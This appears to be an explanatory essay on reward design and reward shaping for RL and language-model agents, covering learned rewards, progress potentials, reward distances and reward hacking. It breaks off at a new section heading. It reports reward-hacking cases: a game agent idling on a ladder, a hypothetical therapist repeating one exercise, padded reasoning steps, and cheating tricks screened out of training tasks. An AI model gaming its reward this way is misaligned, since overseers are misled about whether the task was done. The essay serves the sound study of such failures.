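Suppose the learned reward for holding a parcel is 1 instead of −1, an error of 2 points where a delivery is worth 100. Holding the parcel forever then averages 1 per step, while delivering averages 0.99, because each delivery is followed by another long wait. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to hold the parcel forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

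Raters who care about the future push the error in exactly this direction. Holding a parcel is unpleasant in itself but only one step from a delivery, so its value is 97 points higher than that of waiting. Marklund and colleagues describe the learned reward as a mixture,

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is the degree to which it confuses the two. With these numbers, a β just above 0.02 is enough to make the robot keep its parcel. The paper proves that any fixed β above zero is enough if M is sufficiently large and ε sufficiently small.

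An advantage score would avoid the trap, which comes from scoring states by their level of value. Relative to the best long-run average, holding the parcel for another step has an advantage of −1.97, and delivering it has an advantage of 0.

A common way of learning rewards can produce this level. Suppose raters judge by bootstrapped return, and each pair shows two single steps from the same state. The program assumes instead that they judge by partial return, with a reward that depends only on the state. Because both clips start in the same state, the program can explain a rater's choice only by the states the steps lead to. With unlimited data and enough different comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so β is 1. Longer clips produce some mixture of reward and value.

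Two properties make an environment vulnerable:

- The agent can't return often to the states with high reward.
- The agent can easily stay in, or keep returning to, states with high value but a reward well below average.

In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. The agent can collect the learned reward for the top rung indefinitely, whereas completing the level ends the game.

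Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and then builds up to longer periods. If the learned reward is given for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. A provider who noticed could correct this, but the therapist might then repeat another intermediate step instead.

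The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur more widely, but they think their definition is too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The ladder shows that something similar can happen in practice, but it doesn't show how often.

### Raters of language models

People who rate a language model usually compare two replies to the same prompt. Each reply is a clip with a single step, and the program learns one score for it. During training, the model learns to produce replies with high scores as if nothing after the reply mattered, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero.

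Knox and colleagues point out that the score could equally be an advantage. If raters prefer the reply that is best for the whole conversation, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct even if later turns matter. The calculation is the same under both interpretations, so the success of this kind of training isn't evidence for one over the other.

The difference would matter if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation. Suppose raters like clarifying questions because they lead to better answers later. If the score is an exact advantage, a useful question earns zero and an unnecessary one earns less than zero, so the model gains nothing by asking more than it needs to. If the score gives the question a positive reward for some of its value, the model may earn more by asking one question after another than by answering.

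Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers don't yet widely train on choices between multi-turn conversations. Other studies they review found that raters sometimes override their own judgement when they believe they are training a system, and that raters interpret principles such as helpfulness differently. We can't tell from the delivery game which of the three models describes people who rate conversations, because its participants knew what every move cost and could count the squares to the destination, while someone reading half a conversation has to guess how it will continue.

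## How do current systems score progress?

Language-model agents now take on jobs that run for dozens of steps, such as repairing a company's sales records from the command line. Developers can often write a program that accepts or rejects the finished work, and use the result as the task reward. As with the floor robot's docking prize, an agent that never finishes never receives a reward to learn from. Several recent methods therefore add a progress score. They mostly rely on the same differences of a potential Φ and differ mainly in where Φ comes from.

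### When every attempt fails

Many developers train these agents with *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task G times, and the software compares the return R of each attempt with the others:

advantage = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt fails under a pass-or-fail reward, every return is 0 and so is every advantage, so the agent learns nothing from the group.

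*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a group is wasted because every attempt in it fails. With eight attempts per group, an agent with a 5% success rate wastes 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and one with a 1% success rate wastes 92%. Doubling the group to 16 attempts still wastes 44% of groups at a 5% success rate, and uses twice as much compute per group. Such low rates are realistic for long tasks. Before the researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, it solved only 3.2% of their training tasks.

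When only one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the seven failures all get the same negative advantage, whether they stopped one command short of the goal or did nothing useful.

### A hidden correct world

Hu and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, built 1,170 training tasks by starting from the answers. In one task, the agent has to turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database and two reports. A program generates complete and correct records of an invented business's customers, products and transactions. It writes them to files, then damages the files according to a recorded plan, for instance by duplicating or deleting records. The agent sees only the damaged files, while the intact records serve as a hidden answer key for the finished database and every intermediate stage.

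The potential Φ is a weighted sum over a set of checkpoints, typically eight. A scorer compares the agent's current files with the hidden records and gives each checkpoint a mark from 0 to 1. The software then lowers that mark, if necessary, to the lowest mark among all the checkpoints it depends on. If c_v is the resulting mark for checkpoint v, and the weights w_v add up to 1, then

Φ(s) = Σ w_v · c_v(s).

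The cap matters because a later stage can look finished when the work it depends on is faulty. Suppose the three-tile floor needs sweeping, mopping and polishing in that order, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Without the cap, a robot that has swept and polished every tile but mopped only one would score 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. With the cap, the polishing counts for a third of its weight, and Φ is 0.53. In the retail task, totals that the agent calculates from a wrong sales table earn nothing.

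On each turn, the agent earns 0.25 times the change in Φ, so overwriting a correct table with a corrupted one costs it points. The untouched files have a Φ of zero. The gains therefore add up to the final level, and the return for an attempt is

R = (1 for a pass, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final).

To pass, the agent must submit work that satisfies a strict checker. A pass earns 1.25, and a failure earns at most 0.25.

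To see whether Φ separates failures, Hu and colleagues ran the 27B model on 12 versions of the retail task, with eight attempts at each before training and eight after. None of the 192 attempts passed, so a pass-or-fail reward would have provided no training signal in any of the 24 groups of eight. Φ varied within every group. Attempts tended to stop at recognisable stages, such as a Φ of 0.26 with every table partly loaded, or 0.69 with the database structure and the sales table complete. In one group, two attempts submitted an incomplete database and five ran out of context, the amount of text the model may use. The eighth completed the database but never submitted it, so it earned 0.25 instead of 1.25.

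### An objective changed on purpose

Potential-based shaping sets Φ to zero at the end of each run so that the objective stays unchanged. Here, the gains in every failed attempt would add up to zero, and a group of failures would again have no differences to compare. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential and acknowledge that this changes the objective.

Paying the gains turn by turn doesn't change it any further. Without discounting, the return from turn t onward is

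(1 for a pass, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × [Φ(final) − Φ(before turn t)].

The agent's action on turn t can't affect the potential before that turn, so subtracting that potential doesn't favour one action over another. The subtraction can only change how noisy learning is.

An appendix to the paper shows that, after the change, any attempt that passes still outscores any attempt that fails, so no single attempt gains by giving up a pass for more partial progress. If an agent can learn to pass every time, doing so is still best. But the average return of an agent that passes only sometimes also depends on how its failures end.

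Suppose agent A passes 10% of the time and its failures end with Φ at 0.9, while agent B passes 20% of the time and its failures end with Φ at 0.1. Their average returns are

- A: 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33
- B: 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.27

The formula prefers A, although B succeeds twice as often.

Hu and colleagues put a limit on such reversals. If λ is the weight on Φ and p is the lower of the two success rates, a reversal is possible only when the gap between the rates is less than

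λ(1 − p)/(1 + λ).

With λ at 0.25, the gap is always below 20 percentage points. The limit is 6 points for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, but 19 points for one that succeeds 3% of the time, which is more than six times its success rate. The limit therefore protects least on the hard tasks that the progress score is meant for.

A smaller λ tightens this limit but doesn't change the advantages when every attempt in a group fails. Φ is then the whole objective, and λ cancels out because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Two failures with Φ at 0.2 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1 and +1 whether λ is 0.25 or 0.001. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Yu Wang in which agents trained with GRPO collapsed because the added score didn't match the task. They consider their own method safe because Φ measures exact progress towards the hidden correct world.

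### Guarding the score, and what training achieved

That argument holds only if an agent can't easily raise Φ by cheating. Before admitting a task, the software tries 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting empty output, copying the input or looking up private files. Each must earn zero from both the progress scorer and the strict checker. Φ must also rise to 1 along a correct solution and fall when something damages finished work. The progress scorer and the strict checker share no code, so a bug in one doesn't carry over to the other. These checks cover tricks the researchers thought of, but a model could still discover another during training.

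After training, the 27B model solved 5 of 18 test tasks in computing and mathematics at least once in five attempts, up from 3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also solved 5, so the paper describes the small model as matching them. But the trained model passed 16% of individual attempts, up from 12%, while the two larger models passed 28%. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of command-line work, the trained model's success rate rose from 4% to 10%, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.

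Hu and colleagues also trained a larger open model, GLM-5.3-Flash. On the same Terminal-Bench tasks, its single-attempt success rate rose from 29% to 37%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%. Training had made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

The researchers tested the reward itself by training a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different reward formulas. The mean score in the table includes partial credit for incomplete work.

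| Reward during training | Mean score per attempt | Tasks solved in five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Pass, plus the level of Φ on each turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Pass, plus the gain in Φ on each turn | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

Both progress scores beat the pass-or-fail reward, which left the model no better than before training. Training steps with the pass-or-fail reward also took longer, probably because the software discards groups with no differences in reward and samples new ones. The evidence that scoring gains works better than scoring levels is weaker, since the mean scores are equal and a single task separates the two. Hu and colleagues report that the level score led to longer attempts, more of which ran out of context before submitting. A formula that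 rewards the same high Φ on every turn could well have this effect. But the comparison changed two things at once, because the level score also credited each turn only with its own reward, while the gain score credited it with later progress too.

The gain score must also be adjusted for turn number, because late turns have less progress left to make and so have smaller returns. Comparing them with an average over all turns would undervalue late work, so the software compares each turn's return with those of the same-numbered turn in the other attempts. When the researchers used an overall average instead, the mean score was 0.28 and the model solved 1 of 18 tasks.

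### Learning from attempts that passed the same way

Few real tasks come with a hidden answer key. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, estimate Φ from the agent's own attempts. Within a group of attempts at one task, the software finds every moment at which the agent saw exactly the same text. Φ for that observation is the average return from there onward, over all the visits. A step from s to s' then scores

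γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

with γ normally set to 1. On the last step of an attempt, the actual result takes the place of Φ(s').

One of the test environments is ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Suppose the agent has to put a heated mug in a cabinet. Four attempts reach the closed cabinet and one of them succeeds, so Φ is 0.25 there, ignoring discounting. Two of the four open the cabinet, including the one that succeeds, so Φ is 0.5 with the cabinet open. Opening it therefore scores +0.25, even in the attempt that later failed. Walking to a countertop that only failed attempts visited scores −0.25. In a failed attempt, a score based only on that attempt's own result would penalize both actions equally.

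The software standardises the scores among steps that start from the same observation. It then multiplies them by (1 − success rate)² and adds them to an existing score for each step, which is based on the attempt's own result. If half the attempts succeed, the multiplier is 0.25. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, a small model reached 89.7% success with the existing score alone, 87.6% with the potential added at full strength and 93.0% with the potential reduced by the multiplier.

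This method spreads evidence from successes to failures, so it can't help a group with no successes. In such a group, every Φ is zero, apart from the effect of any penalties for invalid actions, so the multiplier has nothing to multiply even though it is at its largest. The method also requires exact matches between observations. A clock on the screen would make every state look new, and the potential would then contribute nothing.

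Results were mixed against HGPO, the strongest earlier method. With the small model, success in a simulated online shop rose from 71.5% to 75.0%, but success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell from 90.2% to 88.7%. With a larger model, the shop results were 78.5% and 79.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

If Φ were the exact value of each state under the current policy, the step score would on average equal the action's advantage, and the objective would stay the same. In practice, Φ is estimated from a handful of attempts, changes with every batch and enters training as a standardised advantage instead of a reward. Zheng and colleagues therefore don't claim the shaping guarantee.

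### A pretrained model as judge

A model trained on many descriptions of household chores may already rate a heated mug as further along than a cold one. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to score progress without training a special evaluator.

Each task has an ordered list of milestones, prepared from the task description and one successful run by an expert. Each milestone has a value, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. During training, a pretrained model reads what the agent has done so far and identifies the furthest milestone that matches the agent's progress. Φ is the value of that milestone.

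The researchers first tested how well seven pretrained models could judge progress in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. When asked which of two unfinished attempts had got further, the models were right 92.5% of the time on average. They were less accurate at placing a single attempt on the list of milestones, averaging 74.7%, where guessing would score 20% or less. Qwen3-VL-32B, the vision-language model chosen as the judge for training, placed 87% of cases correctly in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

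Each step earns the task reward plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s), as in potential-based shaping. But the software then discounts later rewards by γρ instead of γ, where ρ is a number from 0 to 1. If ρ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel. If it is lower, the potential k steps ahead keeps a weight of

γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹.

When γ is 1 and ρ is 0.9, this is the plain gain score with a discount factor of 0.9. It favours early progress, as in the ten-step floor example. Zhao and colleagues want this effect, and they point out that the objective differs from the original when ρ is between 0 and 1.

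The lower discount factor also shrinks the reward for finishing. With the same numbers, a success 30 steps away counts for only 4% of its full value, so the return for early steps depends almost entirely on the judge's scores.

The method beat GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward in all six comparisons, which covered three models in both environments. The gains ranged from 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points, averaged over three training runs each. The largest was from 66.4% to 74.7%, in ScienceWorld. However, the method gives each step its own advantage, while GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same one, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the judge's knowledge from the benefit of scoring steps individually. Running the same method with a judge that guessed would have separated the two.

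### Progress written as code

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, ask a language model for a progress function before training starts, and then don't need it again. They give GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a description of a simulated robot's task and of the variables that make up its state. GPT-4o divides the task into subtasks such as "grasp object" and writes a program that works out the current subtask and the overall progress Φ. The robot then earns

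γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + a bonus for success.

This is standard potential-based shaping, with the bonus as the task reward. The code stays fixed during training, so the guarantee applies even if GPT-4o wrote a poor progress function. But the published formula doesn't set Φ to zero at the end of a run, so the guarantee is exact only if the software does.

In two of the harder tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, robots trained this way succeeded nearly every time. The other methods Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded less than 15% of the time. All the tests took place in simulators, where a program can read every object's position directly. A robot with only a camera would need another way to find those positions.

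| Method | Source of Φ | Score for a step | Objective unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Hidden answer key | 0.25 × [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] | No, because the final Φ counts |
| Zheng and colleagues | Average returns of repeated states | γΦ(s') − Φ(s), standardised and added to another score | No guarantee |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pretrained model and a list of milestones | γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with later steps discounted by γρ | Not for ρ between 0 and 1 |
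| Zhang and colleagues | Code written by GPT-4o | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | Yes, if the software handles the ending |

So far, the only reported results for these four methods come from their own developers, who tested on different tasks with different models. The success rates therefore don't show which source of Φ is best.

### Steps in a chain of reasoning

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in writing, the state is the problem plus the steps written so far. A natural potential is the chance of reaching the right answer from that state. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes that chance, as well as rewarding a correct final answer.

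One way to estimate the chance of success is to have a model complete the solution many times from the same point. If 2 of 10 completions are correct before a step and 5 of 10 are correct after it, the step scores 0.3. If the next step only restates the problem, the chance stays at 0.5 and the step scores 0. If it is instead a mistake that lowers the chance to 0.1, it scores −0.4.

The result depends on which model completes the solutions. A very strong model may recover from any mistake, and a very weak one may fail even after an excellent step, so the success rate would change little in either case. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate model for the completions, chosen so that its success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

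Other systems train a model to score each step for correctness and then add up the scores, which rewards padding. Three useful steps scored at 0.9 total 2.7, while ten trivially correct steps with the same scores total 9, even if they never reach an answer. Scoring the level of each state, rather than the change between states, causes the same problem in tasks that end, because extra steps can raise the total.

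*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao et al., 2024) found that models learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps. One of its remedies subtracts neighbouring marks from each other, so that most of the sum cancels. *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) replaces the sum with the lowest mark among the steps still to come. An extra step can't raise that minimum, so a model gains nothing by padding its answer.

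Neither remedy makes the marks accurate. When the reward is the difference between successive marks, a model can't score higher by writing more steps, but it can still score higher by ending on a step that the marker overrates. A separate check of the final answer limits how much this can raise the score.

### Where machine-written scores fail

Hu and colleagues ran two experiments in which GPT-5.6, a language model, designed some or all of each task. In the first, it wrote the pass-or-fail checker using only what the agent sees, without the hidden answer key. The software then discarded 88% of the groups of attempts because every attempt in the group had the same result. The 9-billion-parameter model's mean score was 0.25 before training and 0.24 after. In the second, GPT-5.6 created the whole task, starting with the instructions, then the files, checker and solution. The trained model scored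 0.23.

Training on the original tasks with a correct pass-or-fail checker also left the score at 0.25, so machine-written checkers may not be the reason for those poor results. The difference in compute was clearer. Training took 22.3 GPU-hours per step with the checker from the first experiment, compared with 16.7 for the correct one.

Zhang and colleagues compared their robots with others trained using Text2Reward, an earlier method in which a language model directly writes the reward function for the whole task. Text2Reward failed on complex tasks that their method solved. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing one formula for a task with many stages, which their method avoids by dividing the task into subtasks. They also warn that GPT-4o can make reasoning mistakes when it writes the progress function.

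Their most informative failure came when they kept a progress function written by GPT-4o but changed their own formula to reward the robot for the level of Φ at each step instead of the discounted difference. The robot's success rate rose at first, then fell while its total reward kept rising, because some attempts earned a high reward without completing the task. Training remained stable with the difference formula, so the failure came from how the reward used the progress function, which may itself have been sound.

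## How can a formula be checked before it is used?

Zhang and colleagues found the fault in their level formula by training robots on it. A designer can catch many faults earlier and with less effort. The easiest check requires only the formula and a map of the possible steps.

### Searching for loops that pay

One way to check a formula is to draw each state as a point and each possible step as an arrow labelled with its score. The three-tile floor has 8 points and 32 arrows, because in each state the robot can change one of the three tiles or leave them all as they are. If the scores around a closed loop add up to more than zero, the robot can repeat the loop to get a higher total score each time.

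Testing the loops one at a time would take too long on a larger map. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, avoids this. It allows arrows of negative length, so the designer can reverse the sign of every score and use the result as a length. The shortest route is then the one with the highest total score, and each trip around a loop with a positive total score makes the route shorter.

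The program starts at the dirty floor with a total of zero. In each round, it extends the known routes by one step and updates the best total for any floor where this gives an improvement. With eight states, a route that never revisits a state has at most seven steps. If no loop has a positive total, the best totals must settle within seven rounds, so any improvement in the eighth proves that such a loop exists. Here are the best totals, with their signs restored, for floors with 0, 1, 2 and 3 clean tiles.

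| After round | Gain score | One-sided gain score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 4, 5 |
| 8 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 5, 5 |

The gain score passes. The one-sided score and the fixed bonus both fail because of a loop in which the agent dirties a tile and cleans it again. The program finds this loop by tracing the last improvements backwards.

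The level score fails too, but only because it gives 3 points per step for waiting on a clean floor, which is what the owner wants the agent to do. A sharper test for an endless job is to subtract what the intended behaviour earns per step from every score, then search again. Subtracting 3 points from the level score leaves no positive arrow, so no loop earns more than keeping the floor clean. Under the one-sided score, waiting on a clean floor earns 0, so the subtraction changes nothing and the formula still fails.

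Discounting and chance can cause false alarms. With discounting, a shaping term can reward waiting without affecting the best policy, so the designer should leave such terms out of the search. To see the effect of chance, suppose a robot's brush misses half the time, and a formula gives 1 point for cleaning a tile and subtracts 0.8 for dirtying one and 0.5 for each miss. The search finds a loop that gains 0.2 points if the brush works the first time. But the robot misses once per tile on average, which turns the gain into an average loss of 0.3 points per round. When outcomes are random, the designer should calculate the best long-run average reward instead.

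When there are too many states to list, the designer can merge those that the formula treats alike. For these formulas only the number of clean tiles matters, so a floor of twenty tiles needs only 21 points. If each merged arrow keeps the highest score among the arrows it replaces, the merged map may contain score-gaining loops that the full map doesn't, but it can't hide a real one. If no states can be merged this way, a program can test sampled steps together with the steps that undo them, though finding no score-gaining loop in the sample doesn't prove that the rest of the map has none.

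### Comparing with a trusted formula

A formula can pass the loop search and still be useless. If the designer gets the sign wrong and writes N(s) − N(s'), no loop gives a net gain in points, but the robot earns points for dirtying tiles. To catch this, the designer can compare the formula with one that people already trust, such as the level score.

Subtracting one formula from the other is no help, because two formulas can differ at every step and still rank policies identically. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping terms and positive multiples. It first converts each formula R to a canonical form:

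C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

S and S' are states picked at random and independently, A is a random action, and E averages over them. If someone adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R, the averages change by exactly the opposite amount, so the canonical form stays the same. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of steps:

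distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for equivalent formulas, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Suppose all eight floors are equally likely, so a random floor has 1.5 clean tiles on average, and γ is 0.9. The level score becomes 0.9 × (N(s') − 1.5) and the gain score becomes 0.1 × (N(s') − 1.5). The first is nine times the second, so their distance is 0, as it should be for two formulas that rank policies identically over endless runs. The formula with the wrong sign is at distance 1 from both. If each of the 56 combinations of floor and action counts equally, the one-sided score is at distance 0.65, so it has little in common with the trusted score.

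Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm. If the robot uses the best policy for formula B, its loss under the trusted formula A is at most

16K × (size of A) × distance / (1 − γ),

where K is larger if the chosen steps poorly cover those the best policies take. This limit is loose. On the three-tile floor, K is 56 and a robot that never cleans loses 24.39 points of level score. The distance has to be below about 0.0016 before the theorem rules out a loss that large.

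In practice, the distance can be more informative than the theorem. The researchers tested the distance in a simulated maze where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Two reward functions, one learned from labels and one from preferences, were 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one. Agents trained on them got average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two others, learned by adversarial imitation, were 0.57 and 0.78 from the true one, and their agents got −27 and −31.

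The researchers then designed a reward function, "Mirage", to expose a weakness in their own method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gave more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on steps taken by a random agent and almost zero on an expert's steps, because neither agent often went near the spot. Yet an agent trained on Mirage scored −30. On a mixture of random and expert steps, the distance rose to 0.40. In the floor example, a sample of steps in which the robot never dirties a tile would also hide the fault in the one-sided score.

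### Steps that can't happen

EPIC's averages include impossible steps. On the three-tile floor, half of the 64 pairs of floors are more than one step apart. With twenty tiles, only 21 of the roughly one million floors can follow a given floor. A handwritten formula gives sensible numbers even for these impossible steps, but a learned one may give any number. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, which no training data would include.

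Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to pick the states in the averages:

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

Here S' is a state that could follow s, and S'' is one that could follow s'. On the floor, the level and gain scores both become multiples of the same quantity, N(s') minus the average number of clean tiles after a random action from s, so their distance is again zero.

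In a simulated robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward function learned from labels with one learned from preferences. Agents trained on the label-learned reward got a return of 82, and those trained on the preference-learned reward got 33. EPIC put the preference-learned reward slightly nearer the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182. DARD correctly put the label-learned reward nearer, at 0.050 against 0.064. But DARD works badly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because small errors in a learned reward then dominate the comparison. It can also still include impossible steps, since S'' need not be reachable from S'.

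### A distance with guarantees in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignores how a formula divides its reward among the possible outcomes of an action. One member uses the canonical form

E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' is the random next state and V is the value under any fixed policy. Take a policy of always waiting, with γ at 0.9. Under the level score, each clean tile is then worth 10 points, so the canonical form is N(s) − 10N(s) + 9N(s') = 9 × (N(s') − N(s)). Under both gain scores, waiting is worth nothing, so they keep their original form. Next, the method scales every formula to the same overall size. The level and gain scores become identical. The one-sided score ends up 0.77 from them, on a scale where opposites are 2 apart.

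A STARC distance is zero exactly when two formulas rank all policies the same way. If one formula ranks a new policy above an old one, switching to the new policy can lower the return under the other formula by at most a constant times the distance, measured as a fraction of the gap between that other formula's best and worst possible returns. The largest such loss is also at least another positive constant times the distance, so a large distance always means that some such switch does substantial harm. EPIC lacks both guarantees. However, the theorems prove only that these constants exist, not that they make the bounds tight enough to be useful.

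Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in random worlds with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a STARC distance. In a continuous robot-arm task, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.9 for a shaped copy, which should have been at 0, and 1.7 for the opposite reward. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but the values meant little on their own.

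Researchers still use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought the rewards of vision-language models closer to the true ones, as measured by EPIC, and *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to grade predictions of progress. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data contain few of the transitions these methods average over. They also object that STARC needs value functions, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. They propose a distance designed for sparse data.

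A more basic objection is that designers often have no formula they trust. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) therefore proposes checking whether a formula ranks whole runs the same way a human expert does. An owner who can't write a good formula for a clean floor can probably still say which of two recorded runs went better.

### Trying the formula in a small model

The most direct check is to find the policy that scores highest under the formula and see what it does. A computer can find this policy exactly for three tiles. To judge the policy, the designer needs a separate measure that the robot never receives, like the hidden scores in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A reasonable choice is the number of clean tiles after each step, averaged over 100 steps from a dirty floor.

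The best policies for the level and gain scores both average 2.97. Those for the one-sided score and the fixed bonus average 2.48, because they keep dirtying a tile. The owner would not see this difference by inspecting the floor only after step 99, when all four robots would have three clean tiles and pass.

The model also has to include the robot's possible mistakes. If it left out the actions that dirty a tile, the one-sided score would pass with 2.97. Gleave and colleagues describe two reward functions for a small grid that have the same best policy when every move succeeds. When the agent can slip, one of them makes it take a longer route to avoid a cliff. This difference would not show up in a trial without slipping, but the EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27. The trial is therefore worth repeating with a worn brush, an open door and a higher γ.

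For larger tasks, the designer has to train a policy instead of calculating the best one. A bad result may then come from poor training rather than the formula, and a good result may mean only that the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit a flaw in the formula.

The separate measure can be faulty as well. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots without seeing the reward supplied with each task, which served as the benchmark. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to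 cause severe pain. The only two raters were co-authors of the paper, but the hopping policy's high score shows that the benchmark is faulty without relying on their ratings.

### Only an identical ranking is completely safe

No set of checks can certify a formula that is only nearly right. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

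The proof is short if policies may remember the past. Suppose no change of policy raises the score under one formula and lowers it under the other, and neither formula gives every policy the same score. The two formulas share a best policy and a worst one. A robot can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. For any other policy, each formula has some λ at which this mixture scores the same as the policy. If the two values of λ differ, a mixture with λ halfway between them scores higher than the policy under one formula and lower under the other, which contradicts the assumption. The values must therefore match for every policy, so both formulas rank the policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues need a longer argument for policies without memory.

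Suppose the owner wants the level score, but the designer's formula gives 1 point per step only when the whole floor is clean. If γ is 0.9 and the floor starts dirty, the two formulas agree on three obvious policies.

| Policy | Level score | Whole floor clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, then wait | 24.39 | 7.29 |
| Clean, then dirty and re-clean in turn | 20.94 | 3.84 |
| Never clean | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin: 70% clean then wait, 30% never clean | 17.07 | 5.10 |

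The coin-tossing robot reveals the disagreement. It is worse than the mess-making robot for the owner but better under the designer's formula.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to optimal or close to deterministic, but not if we consider a finite list of policies. In an example from the paper, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and can clean more than one. The rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. A formula that scores each room as 1 never reverses a preference between these choices. If the last room's true value were 3, the formula would reverse one, because it would favour cleaning the first two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the last one alone.

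The theorem doesn't show that a nearly right formula will do harm, because the reversal may be tiny or may never come up in training. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict, since it also counts excellent policies that the formula undervalues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to formulas that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a formula is hackable only if its best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The formula for a wholly clean floor can't be hackable under this definition, because its best policy is also best by the owner's true reward. The one-sided score's best policy has a lower true return than cleaning the floor and leaving it clean, but a higher one than idling for seven steps before doing the same.

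Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment. The cleaning robot's validation has to continue well after the third tile is clean.

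## Does the formula decide what the agent comes to want?

A reward formula ranks every policy, but training produces only one, and not always the highest-ranked one. That policy then has to act in situations that didn't come up in training. A robot trained with the level score may have learned to keep floors clean, to scrub whatever looks dark, or to raise the reading of the sensor that counts clean tiles. As long as these goals lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell which one it learned. Here, what an agent "wants" means the goal it keeps pursuing when such goals call for different actions.

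### Where the formula does decide

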